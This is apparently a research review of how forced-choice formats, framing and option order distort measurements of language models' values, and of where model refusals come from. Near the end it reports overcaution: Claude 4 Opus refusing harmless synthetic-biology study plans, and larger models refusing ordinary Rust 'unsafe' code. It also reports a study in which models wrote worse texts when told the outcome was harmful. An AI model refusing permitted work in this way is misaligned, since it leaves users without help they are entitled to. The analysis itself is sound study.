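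Adding the alternatives also changed which values the choices appeared to favour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned each selected option to one or more of 16 values, and Choi and colleagues compared the results with those from the original two-option format. In the film dilemmas, wisdom rose by 5.8 percentage points among people and by 5.2 to 8.6 among the seven models for which they report detailed shifts. Freedom fell by 4.4 to 7.5 points among those models but by only 0.8 among people. In the AI dilemmas, freedom rose by 4.5 points among people, but for GPT-5 it rose by only 0.8, and wisdom rose by 5.4.

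These shifts could occur without any change in priorities. A classifier would often label a compromise "wisdom", so adding one to every dilemma gives wisdom more chances to be chosen. Even a person who picked at random in both formats could show a shift towards it. Subtracting the shift expected from random picking would give a better estimate of how much people and models favour wisdom.

Choi and colleagues also report that models agree with people more when people choose an alternative. In the film dilemmas where most people chose an alternative, the models did too 69% of the time on average. But the models also chose one 50% of the time when most people had picked one of the original actions. The models follow the human pattern to some extent, but much of the 69% reflects how often they choose alternatives anyway. The instructions may also have encouraged alternatives by stressing feasibility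 and conflict resolution, and the rates varied when the researchers changed the prompt.

### Removing the balanced option

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* dropped its middle option, "Balanced", because every model chose it every time in the pilot, so the results couldn't be used to compare models. The paper then tested 24 models on 17 scenarios, repeating each three times. In one scenario, the model must decide whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all.

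The new format revealed differences between the models, which chose the option that favoured others 65.6% of the time on average, ranging from 47.9% for Mistral Nemo to 85.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The author argues that removing the middle option was necessary to stop models from hedging and that forced choices reveal preferences that hedging hides.

There is a reasonable case for this decision. A model that answers "Balanced" to everything may be using a safe phrase without weighing the situation. Some real decisions also have no middle course, such as the choice in one scenario between swimming out to a drowning stranger and waiting for help. And a test on which every model gets the same score can't show whether a change in training made a model more or less generous.

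But "Balanced" is a substantive answer when the question is how to divide money. Suppose one model would give away $60 of the $100, another would give $40, and each picks the nearer extreme when forced. The first donates everything and the second keeps everything, so a $20 difference becomes the largest possible difference in score. A model that would give $60 also gets the same score as one that would give the full $100. The scenarios also treat an equal split inconsistently. It counts as the altruistic choice in a scenario about dividing $10 anonymously, where the alternative is to keep all $10, but it isn't an option in the $100 scenario.

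The lack of a middle option also affects the paper's main finding, that models overestimate their own altruism. Their questionnaire answers gave an average altruism score of 77.5%, about 12 points above their score in the forced choices. A model that would share equally whenever it could might fairly describe itself as altruistic and still keep everything in some of the forced scenarios. Some of the 12-point gap could therefore come from the forced-choice format.

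The spread of scores also does not prove that the new test measures altruism well. If all 24 models had the same 65.6% chance of choosing the altruistic option on each of 51 independent trials, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points, compared with the 8.8 observed. The redesign also made other changes, such as asking models to advise a friend and to answer with a single letter, so removing "Balanced" may not be the only reason the models' answers diverged.

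Forcing a choice was sensible because the pilot couldn't distinguish between models, but it changed the question from how much a model would give to which extreme it would choose. Although two options are enough for the drowning stranger, the author could have asked for an amount between $0 and $100 in the scenarios about money. This would have let models share and still shown which ones shared more.

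## What decides a forced answer when the model has no clear preference

A model that must answer "A" or "B" will usually name one, even if nothing about the two options favours either. The answer then depends on something else, such as which option comes first, which letter labels each option, the word "yes" or "no", or the phrasing of the question. Researchers can cancel some of these influences by asking the question in several forms and averaging the answers, but they disagree about what the average means.

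Much of the disagreement is about the claim in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

### From forced picks to exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models compare them in pairs. They presented the outcomes as observations about the world, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told the model to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times, then swapped the order of the outcomes and ran it ten more times. If a model picks the parrot nine times when it comes first and five times when it comes second, the recorded preference is 14 out of 20, or 70%.

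From these percentages they estimated a *utility* for each outcome, a number for how much the model favours it. Each utility has a mean μ and a variance v, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model picks outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(v_x + v_y)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of zero into 50% and larger differences into probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. If the means differ by 0.5 and the variances add up to 1, the model should pick x about 69% of the time. The researchers judged coherence partly by how well the utilities predicted comparisons they had left out of the fit. Predictions were better for larger models. Cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x, made up less than 1% of the sampled triples in the largest ones.

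To compare lives, they varied the number of people saved, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

If two countries have the same slope a, the number of lives in the second that equals one life in the first is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). A gap of 0.5 between b₁ and b₂ gives an exchange rate of 1.6 if the slope is 1, but 7.4 if the slope is 0.25. A model whose answers depend little on the number of lives can therefore have an extreme exchange rate even if its preference between countries is slight.

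### The case for reading order effects as indifference

Even the leading models of the time sometimes picked the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. In close comparisons, GPT-4o tended towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly towards "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that an indifferent chooser behaves this way when forced to answer. A person who likes two products equally but must tick a box might always tick the first one, or tick at random. Neither habit shows that the person lacks preferences about other things. With either habit, averaging over both orders of the options gives each option 50%, which correctly records indifference.

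In one of their examples, GPT-4o had to choose between a sum of money and a car. When the sum was $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. In both orders, it picked the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. GPT-4o therefore chose by letter only when the options were close in value.

They also found that averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices across a wide range of models, and that order effects were rarer in larger models. In public replies to critics, Mazeika said that economists commonly use forced choices to measure preferences, and that utility models of this kind already treat a 50% split as indifference. If forced answers were arbitrary, it would be hard to explain why one set of utilities predicts so many of them.

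This is convincing evidence against the view that position determines most of the answers, but it doesn't establish that the model is indifferent whenever position decides. Averaging removes the effect of the model's tendency to answer "A", so it would improve the predictions even if that tendency had overridden weak preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were each highly correlated across different languages, labels and phrasings. But the outcomes they compared included some as different as receiving a parrot and saving a child from a terminal illness. Rewording is unlikely to reverse a preference between outcomes that different, so the overall correlation can stay high while many close comparisons change.

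### Four ways to reach 50%

At least four kinds of behaviour give the same average:

| What the model does | Picks x when x is first | Picks x when y is first | Average for x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no preference and always answers "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Has no preference and picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rejects the question but answers "A" to comply | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Slightly prefers x, but the pull of "A" is stronger | 100% | 0% | 50% |

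Reporting the two orders separately would identify the random picks, but the other three rows would still look alike. The third row is a real possibility for questions about nationality, since GPT-4o always chose "No preference" when Khan and colleagues offered that option.

Small changes to one option can help distinguish these cases. If GPT-4o valued the car and $3,000 equally, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it still answered "A" both times, either its bias toward the letter A outweighs a $100 difference or it has no exact dollar value for the car.

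Raising the amount in steps would show more. Suppose the model switches from the car to the money at $2,000 when the money comes first, but only at $6,000 when the car comes first. If position has an equally strong effect in both orders and utility rises with the logarithm of the amount, as in the curves for lives, the car is worth about $3,500 to the model. The model would then slightly prefer the car to $3,000, even though averaging its answers over the two orders gives 50% at that amount.

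### A reworded question about lives

Averaging over both orders can't remove the influence of wording that is the same in both. A critic tested this by re-running the comparisons of lives on GPT-4o with the published code. In the original wording, option A was that people in one country are saved, and option B was that people in another are saved. The critic added to each option that the other group dies.

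| Exchange rate for GPT-4o | Original wording | Both consequences stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The order of the countries and religions stayed the same, but most of the differences became much smaller. According to the critic, GPT-4o may have interpreted the original question as asking which piece of news was better, without assuming that the people in the other option would die. Alternatively, mentioning the deaths may have made the model more sensitive to the numbers, which would steepen the curves and reduce the exchange rates even if its preference between countries stayed the same.

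Mazeika replied that the prompt was meant to compare states of the world against an assumed baseline, so he would not expect the same utilities after the change. He also reported that an earlier addition, that the patients "would otherwise die", had hardly affected the exchange rates. But he agreed that the models do not have a single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the rates much closer to 1.

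His reply reasonably defends the utilities, but it weakens the claim about trading lives. If stating that the other group dies changes what the model is evaluating, we can't infer from the original rates how many deaths in one country it would accept to prevent one in another. The rates from the reworded question are more relevant, though another wording might change them again.

### How framing moves a yes-or-no answer

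*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* explains more precisely how framing and preference combine. It covers 20 moral dilemmas, ten models in 23 reasoning configurations and about 1.35 million answers. In each dilemma, one action breaks a moral rule for the greater good and the other keeps the rule. A model with a settled view should give opposite answers when asked whether it approves of breaking the rule and whether it opposes doing so. Many models too often answered "yes" to both questions or "no" to both.

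The paper first estimates the model's moral leaning, θ (the Greek letter theta), from numeric ratings of the two actions. It runs from −1, for keeping the rule, to +1, for the greater good. The probability of choosing the greater-good action in a forced question is then

P = σ((θ ± m) / s),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The pull of the framing, m, is added when the framing favours the greater-good action and subtracted when it favours the other. The noise, s, determines how gradually the answers change as the leaning changes. A model with a small s answers almost the same way every time unless θ and m nearly cancel out.

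Suppose a model leans slightly towards the greater good, with θ = 0.2, but has a strong framing pull of m = 0.8 and noise of s = 0.5. In the favourable framing, (0.2 + 0.8) / 0.5 = 2, so the model chooses the greater good 88% of the time. In the unfavourable framing, (0.2 − 0.8) / 0.5 = −1.2, and the rate falls to 23%. A researcher who used only one framing would report either strong support or strong opposition. The average of the two rates is 56%, close to the 60% it would be without any framing effect.

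Averaging works less well if the model is more decisive. The second column below keeps the same leaning but reduces both the framing pull and the noise:

| | θ = 0.2, m = 0.8, s = 0.5 | θ = 0.2, m = 0.4, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Framing favours the greater good | 88% | 99.8% |
| Framing favours the rule | 23% | 12% |
| Average of the two | 56% | 56% |
| With no framing effect | 60% | 88% |

Both averages are 56%, but the answers without framing would be 60% and 88%. If framing moves θ equally far in both directions, the average always falls on the correct side of 50% but can greatly understate how often the model would choose its favoured action without framing. This also applies when researchers average over the order of the options. Given enough answers, Mazeika and colleagues' method should therefore preserve the direction of a weak preference, but a result near 50% doesn't prove that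 the preference is weak or absent.

Framing has the greatest effect in the dilemmas that are closest for the model. With m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, a model with θ = 0 chooses the greater good 88% of the time in one framing and 12% in the other. With θ = 0.8, it does so more than 99% of the time in both. A test made up of easy questions can therefore make a model look robust to framing. Only three of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were close for Gemini 3 Flash. Its average effect was also small because two larger biases offset each other, one towards the word "no" and one towards the first answer listed.

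### Which models show the effect

All 23 configurations showed at least one effect distinguishable from zero. Some models favoured a particular word or position, while others tended to agree with whatever the question proposed. To isolate the tendency to agree, the paper replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as "A" and "B", and varied their meaning and order. The table shows both results on a scale from −1 to 1. Negative numbers in the second column mean that the model favoured "no" or the answer listed last.

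| Model and setting | Difference between yes-no framings | Pull towards affirming |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | +0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, two settings | +0.07 and +0.12 | +0.26 and +0.32 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | +0.01 | +0.22 |

The figures for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 come from fewer usable answers than planned, but the effects are very large. GPT-5.6-Luna seems almost unaffected in its yes-no answers alone. In that format "yes" always affirms the question, so an aversion to the word "yes" can cancel out a tendency to affirm. A researcher who asked Luna whether it approved of protecting privacy might record an answer in favor of privacy that came partly from how the question was phrased.

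Reasoning reduced the largest effects. The difference for Sonnet 4.5 moved 0.70 points closer to zero, and Claude Opus 5 had only small effects at its highest reasoning setting. Luna's yes-no difference hardly changed with more reasoning, but its pull towards affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22. These results cover only a few well-known dilemmas. θ also comes from numeric ratings that may have biases of their own, though the ratings varied much less with wording than the yes-no answers did in the worst cases.

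### Whether forced answers fit together

If a model prefers a clean river to a pet parrot, it should also prefer an even cleaner river to the parrot. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this consistency with 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed statements, ten times in each order. A model passed the test for a given statement if it never chose the outcome less often as the outcome improved.

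The models knew which versions were better. When they compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But they passed the test against other statements only 59.5% of the time. The results for five models tested with and without reasoning were:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
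| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped most of these models, while size made no consistent difference. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that Mazeika and colleagues overstated how coherent models' values are and how much coherence depends on scale.

The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. The choice rates mostly rose as the outcomes improved, and a curve that was never allowed to fall explained about 93% of their variation. The low pass rates therefore show that a utility model can capture the general pattern of a model's choices and still be wrong about many of the close ones, not that models choose arbitrarily.

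A model can also pass without having any preferences. If it always answered "A", it would choose every version of the outcome half the time, and since that rate never falls, it would score 100%. A model that always preferred the parrot, however clean the river, would also pass. This may partly explain the high scores of Opus 4.6, whose choice rates were notably flat. To catch such cases, Ajayi and colleagues also test whether choices respond to the improvements at all. Opus 4.6 with reasoning showed a clear response in only 58% of cases, compared with 77.2% for the average model.

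Consistency also depended on the subject. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the time on outcomes about life and species, but only 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. This matters when ranking values because dilemmas usually involve contested subjects like the last two.

### Several orderings in one model

Conflicting answers might also arise because a model switches between different orders of priority. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this idea on seven open models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. In one task, the models chose which of two people to sacrifice for every pair in a set of 50 characters from the Moral Machine. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

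Their statistical test uses a rule that holds for any single ordering with equal, independent noise. If x beats y 70% of the time and y beats z 80% of the time, x must beat z at least 80% of the time. Nearly all the models broke this rule more than chance would allow on nearly all the tasks, even when the researchers examined one wording and one order at a time.

This doesn't directly refute the utilities in *Utility Engineering*, because they allow some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. Then x beats y 84% of the time and y beats z 63% of the time, but x beats z only 75% of the time, which breaks the rule even though the mean utilities are consistently ordered. The cycle in GPT-OSS 20B's answers is stronger evidence against them, because such utilities can produce a cycle only through sampling error.

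Chawla and colleagues then fitted up to five orderings to each model's answers, as if the model used one of them at random for each question. They also allowed for purely random picks, because models often decline moral questions or claim to choose at random. On the Moral Machine task, Gemma 4 31B needed one ordering, Gemma 3 12B about two and GPT-OSS 20B about four, compared with about 2.6 for human participants. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed 4.9, but because the limit was five, this mainly shows that its answers were hard to fit. Allowing several orderings improved predictions for held-out pairs in most cases, especially on the Moral Machine task and a factual task about radioactive half-lives.

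The factual tasks give a reason not to assume that each ordering represents a separate set of values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 American cities, two of its fitted orderings placed Denver third and the main one placed it 41st. The model was presumably confused about Denver's population rather than holding several opinions about it. Its orderings on moral questions might reflect different values, or they might come from similar confusion about particular cases.

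In either case, a 50% average could also come from a model that firmly chooses x whenever it uses one ordering and y whenever it uses another. Recording this as indifference would be misleading, because a user who asks once will get a firm answer either way.

### What consistency can prove

If a model picks privacy over care regardless of which is listed first, and does so across several wordings and repeated runs, then random guessing and a bias toward one answer letter are poor explanations. The answer must depend on the two values or on how the question describes them.

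As with the phone cases in Ren and colleagues' experiment, though, a systematic lean does not necessarily reflect a priority. A model that settled every close choice between countries alphabetically would pick Brazil over Japan on every run, whichever was listed first. Its choices would never form a cycle, and fitted utilities would predict them perfectly.

Inconsistent answers on one subject also don't show that a model lacks preferences on every subject. A model that gives contradictory answers about religion may still consistently favor saving more lives, and the results by subject suggest that many models fit this pattern. Researchers can keep the comparisons that stay stable and report the others as unresolved.

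Researchers can distinguish a priority from a tie-breaker by measuring how much it takes to reverse the choice. A tie-breaker matters only when the options are otherwise equal, so one extra life on the other side should reverse it, while a strong priority should hold against several. With the original wording in the re-run, it would take seven American lives to outweigh one Japanese life for GPT-4o, which looks like a strong priority. When the prompt states both consequences, two would be enough, so nationality would decide the choice only when the numbers were nearly equal.

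## Whether forced choices match free answers and conduct

Forced choices, however consistent, would be of little use if the model followed other priorities when it answered freely or carried out tasks. Researchers have therefore compared forced choices with free answers, advice, moves in games and the quality of a model's writing. The match ranges from almost perfect to none, depending largely on how closely the other setting resembles the forced choice.

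### Political opinions without the instruction to choose

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compares language models' forced choices with their free answers, and many later studies cite it. It uses the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each one. The propositions are opinions rather than value dilemmas, but the format is a forced choice. Of 12 earlier articles that gave the test to language models, ten used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

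Röttger and colleagues kept the list of answers but removed the instruction to pick one. Four of their ten models then gave no valid answer to any proposition. These were the small open model Zephyr, both versions of GPT-4 and one of the two versions of GPT-3.5. The other version of GPT-3.5 gave a single valid answer. The two Mistral models gave the most valid answers, but even they gave none for about a quarter of the propositions.

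The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but only six were outright refusals. Another 63 hedged by arguing for both sides, and 22 argued for one side. Those 22 would be the most useful to compare with forced answers, because they show which way a model leaned without being told to choose.

Röttger and colleagues then tried four instructions to force a choice. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the harshest added that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 still gave few or no valid answers. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned dire consequences, while one Mistral model complied every time. The choice of instruction therefore affects which models get a score at all. This part of the experiment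 measured how many answers were valid, not whether a harsher instruction changed which side they took.

The wording of the question changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten such paraphrases, its answers were contradictory on 23 of the 62 propositions, and a Mistral model's were on 14. Both models stayed on the libertarian left throughout, so their general direction was more stable than their answers on particular issues.

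### The same propositions in free text

For a more realistic test, Röttger and colleagues asked these two models to write something, such as a blog post, about each proposition. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the questionnaire but mostly disagreed with them in free text. The Mistral model did the same on 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

This pattern is too one-sided to be random instability, which should have produced some reversals in the other direction. One plausible cause is a tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) lists this tendency as a possible artifact of agree-or-disagree scales, so it also tests some of its wording changes in open text. Models may also write opinion pieces against a proposition more easily than for it.

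Röttger and colleagues report that the free answers were generally more right-leaning and libertarian. But if all the reversals run from agreement to disagreement, their political direction depends on how the test's propositions are worded. Disagreeing with "the rich are too highly taxed" moves a model to the left, while disagreeing with the opposite statement would move it to the right. Researchers would need to present both the original and the opposite of each proposition to tell a political shift from a general drop in agreement.

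The free-text prompts still asked for a "clear stance", so the obligation to take a side doesn't explain the reversals either. The prompts differed in the list of answers and the situation. Free text is also an imperfect standard of comparison. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 13 propositions when the writing task changed, for instance from a blog post to a podcast, and the Mistral model did so on 10.

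All these models are now old, and their rates of valid answers are weak evidence about current systems. The questionnaire is still used, and *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) extends the method to 14 languages. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) collected more than 260 million responses and kept the fixed answers because longer replies would have taken too much computing. Fixed answers are a reasonable compromise for measuring a model's general political leaning, but Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that they are a poor one for measuring its view on a single issue.

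### Free answers to value conflicts

Liu and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with value conflicts in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*. According to *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the models shifted from protective values towards personal ones in open-ended evaluation. A hospital or school that relied on a multiple-choice ranking might therefore expect more caution from a model than it would get in conversation. The shift alone doesn't show that the multiple-choice answers were wrong, since a conversation may give the model reasons, absent from a list of options, to respect a person's wishes.

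In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested ten more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model answered 1,440 questions about value conflicts in its own words. In one scenario, a nation plans a huge water project that would secure its regional dominance but devastate ecosystems downstream. GPT-4o then rated how closely each reply followed a given value, on a scale from 1 to 6. Hedged replies stay in the data because a reply can get a middling rating without picking a side.

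Some prompts demanded an immediate and binding choice, ruled out compromise and neutral answers, and warned that delay would cause systemic failure. With these prompts, security rose relative to the other values in all ten models, by an average of 0.58 points, and hedonism fell in all ten, by 0.47. Tradition fell in nine. These shifts were about as large as those between an abstract questionnaire and the concrete conflicts.

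Models favoured security more when forced to choose, but the prompt also included a warning of systemic failure. That warning is a good reason to put security first, so it could explain the whole shift. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on one model with low, standard and high pressure, and the shifts were similar (their average correlation was 0.835). This makes it unlikely that one particular wording produced the result, but it doesn't separate the effect of banning compromise from the effect of urgency. A prompt that banned compromise without mentioning an emergency would separate them.

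### Choosing and advising in other settings

The best evidence that models' forced choices match their behavior elsewhere comes from settings that still ask for a choice. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which one painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The models replied in their own words, and the researchers checked whether each answer named the option with the highest utility, as estimated from forced choices. The largest models named that option more than 60% of the time.

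The strength of this match as evidence depends on the number of options. A random pick would match the favourite half the time with two paintings but only 10% of the time with ten. A museum has many paintings, so the result is presumably well above chance. But it doesn't show that the model would rank paintings without being asked to, because the question still asks for exactly one. The model might also name the best-known painting in both formats because that painting appears most often in its training data, in which case the two answers would match without expressing a priority.

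Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether models' preferences predict their advice. They had five leading models choose between pairs drawn from 72 entities, and turned the choices into Elo ratings. In separate queries, they asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to, and rated the entities from those answers too. The two sets of ratings correlated very closely (0.94 to 0.98), but the questions were also very similar, since each offered two names and asked for one.

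In the other, more informative advice question, the models had to distribute $100,000 among 36 of the entities. They could have given each the same amount, about $2,778, but their recommendations followed their preference rankings, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.91. If the rankings existed only because the models had to name a winner, these correlations should have been weaker once the models could divide the money equally.

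The researchers did constrain the models' answers, though, by making each one begin with a statement of compliance and repeating a question up to 100 times if the reply was invalid. Without the opening statement, all five models refused more often when asked about entities they ranked low. The correlation between an entity's rank and the number of attempts needed was between 0.57 and 0.83. So the preferences the models showed in forced choices also predicted when they would decline to advise.

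Choices match conduct less closely in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares one-off decisions, of the kind economists use to measure preferences, with moves in strategic games. The one-off decisions implied more concern for a partner's payoff than the moves did. Every model also appeared to care a lot about the environment in the one-off decisions, but substantially less in the games. Part of the difference may arise because a player's best move in a game often depends on what it expects the other player to do. A model that expects its partner to exploit it may play selfishly even if it would share in a one-off decision.

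### Whether a preferred outcome changes effort

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They used Mazeika and colleagues' method to estimate seven models' utilities from forced choices. The outcomes covered policies and saving lives, which varied by religion, nationality and animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out forced choices, so the rankings were highly consistent.

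The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcomes. The researchers ran similar comparisons with other changes to the prompt:

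| Text that might differ | Compared with | Share of comparisons it won |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a high-utility outcome | Written for a low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Written after an appeal to make a great effort | Written without the appeal | 76.8% |
| Written as a "world-class" writer or translator | Written as a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Written for a harmful outcome | Written with no outcome specified | 40.5% |

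The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so there could be a small effect, but it would be much smaller than the effect of asking for more effort. Larger gaps in utility didn't help either, and results were similar when the models could reason before writing essays. The models had room to improve, since texts written for high-utility outcomes were no better than ordinary texts, while texts written after the appeal to effort were clearly better.

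The harmful outcomes led to worse writing, so the models did not simply ignore the sentence about funding. This comparison doesn't exactly match the test of utilities, because Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. They also removed refusals before judging the texts, so the figure of 40.5% leaves out the strongest reactions.

Slama and colleagues found a similar gap between advice and performance. They told models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for an entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no clear relationship. In the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred entities. The researchers found no effect on harder tasks with software tools,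 but they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that forced-choice utilities do not act as incentives. Their results are good evidence against assuming that a model will quietly work harder for the countries or policies it ranks highly, at least for the models they tested, which did not include the latest frontier systems. The results are much weaker evidence against using forced choices to predict other choices, because each writing prompt mentioned only one outcome and the model never had to sacrifice one for another. Similarly, a surgeon might believe that a child should get the last available operation before an elderly man, and still operate on both with equal care.

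### Separating distortion from a different question

When forced and free answers differ, forcing may have distorted the model's answer. Or the model may have been answering a different question in the free setting, so both answers could be accurate. Most of the comparisons above change several things at once, so they can't distinguish these explanations.

A better experiment would vary the obligation to choose separately from the task. Researchers could give a model the same kidney cases as a questionnaire and as a request to draft a recommendation to a hospital. For each task, half of the prompts would require the model to pick a patient, and the other half would say that it may decline or propose something else. The table gives invented figures for how often a model might favour the younger patient under each explanation. They cover only cases that the model decides in all four versions,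 so refusals of hard cases can't produce the difference.

| Version | If forcing distorts the answer | If the task changes the question |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, must choose | 80% | 80% |
| Questionnaire, may decline | 60% | 80% |
| Recommendation, must choose | 80% | 60% |
| Recommendation, may decline | 60% | 60% |

A study that compares only a forced questionnaire with a free recommendation would find 80% and 60% under both explanations, so the two middle rows are needed to tell them apart. Mahajan and colleagues' published answers could already supply the two questionnaire rows for their models. Röttger and colleagues' free-text experiment resembles changing the task while still requiring a choice, so its reversals are evidence that the setting matters, not that forcing a choice distorts answers.

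The experiment would need many cases, because a model that usually declines when allowed to would leave few free answers to compare with its forced ones. Close agreement in those few cases would not prove that the forced answers are reliable in the cases it declined.

Researchers should also ask each version at least twice, since some mismatch is normal even when the prompts are identical. Suppose a model leans the same way in both settings, and each answer follows that lean 90% of the time. Two independent answers will then agree in 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of cases. An 82% agreement rate between forced and free answers is therefore what we would expect from this model without any distortion, but it would be a sign of distortion in a model that repeats its own answers 99% of the time.

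## Where refusals come from and how stable they are

A refusal can occur without any comparison of the two values in a dilemma. When a model declines to say whether a kidney should go to the patient who would live longer or the one who cares for dependents, it may be following a rule from its developer or repeating a kind of reply that earned good ratings in training. A separate filter may have blocked the question, or the researcher's software may have counted a badly formatted answer as a refusal. None of these refusals shows how the model ranks years of life against care for dependents.

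### Rules, ratings and filters

Developers write down how they want their models to behave and train the models accordingly. Anthropic's constitution sets out the company's ideals for Claude's behaviour. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic uses this document at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce synthetic training data. If such a document favours restraint on some subject, the model may learn to decline a whole class of questions, whatever the details of a particular dilemma.

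The written rules don't settle what caused a given refusal, because training can fail to produce the behaviour they describe. Anthropic warns in *Claude's constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals. A refusal by Claude could therefore be what Anthropic intended or an accident of training.

People's ratings can influence how a model refuses as well as whether it does. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* cites user research in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave some information or redirected them. A model trained on ratings like these might learn to add a discussion of transplant ethics when it refuses to answer the kidney question. A reader could easily mistake that discussion for evidence that the model had weighed the patients' claims.

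A filter is a separate program that screens requests or replies and can block them regardless of what the model would have written. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* tested 16 models on 200 harmful requests, and error messages showed that a filter had blocked 2% of the requests. The paper left these cases out of its analysis of refusals, which was sensible because the models had written nothing to analyse.

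Filters can also block harmless questions. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks for a study plan in synthetic biology. Claude 4 Opus refused many such requests that Claude 4 Sonnet answered. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a filter that Anthropic had added to Opus, aimed particularly at biological risks. Someone who knew only the two models' refusal rates might have concluded that Opus gave more weight to safety and less to education.

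Models can also refuse a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for code that uses "unsafe" types, a standard feature of the Rust programming language. The larger models refused, while the smaller ones correctly treated the request as harmless. Models could likewise refuse a dilemma because it mentions drugs or weapons in passing.

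### What OpenAI's rules ask for

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. Zhang and colleagues examined the April 2025 edition, then the only detailed public document of its kind. Some of its principles encourage restraint on contested questions. The model should "assume an objective point of view" and should not "have an agenda". Other principles encourage engagement. Under these, "no topic is off limits", and the model should be willing to present views from across the spectrum of opinion and should "assume best intentions" on the user's part.

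These principles are compatible on many questions, but together they encourage a model to discuss a dilemma rather than settle it. A model could satisfy most of them by setting out the case for each patient without choosing one. A researcher would record this as a hedge, although the model might only be following instructions about how to handle disagreement.

In other cases, the rules conflict over whether to answer at all. Zhang and colleagues found that when a user asks for information that has a legitimate use in research but could also do harm, answering can break the restrictions on dangerous content, while refusing can break the instruction to assume best intentions. The spec doesn't list every risk, so whether the model answers may be an unplanned result of its training.

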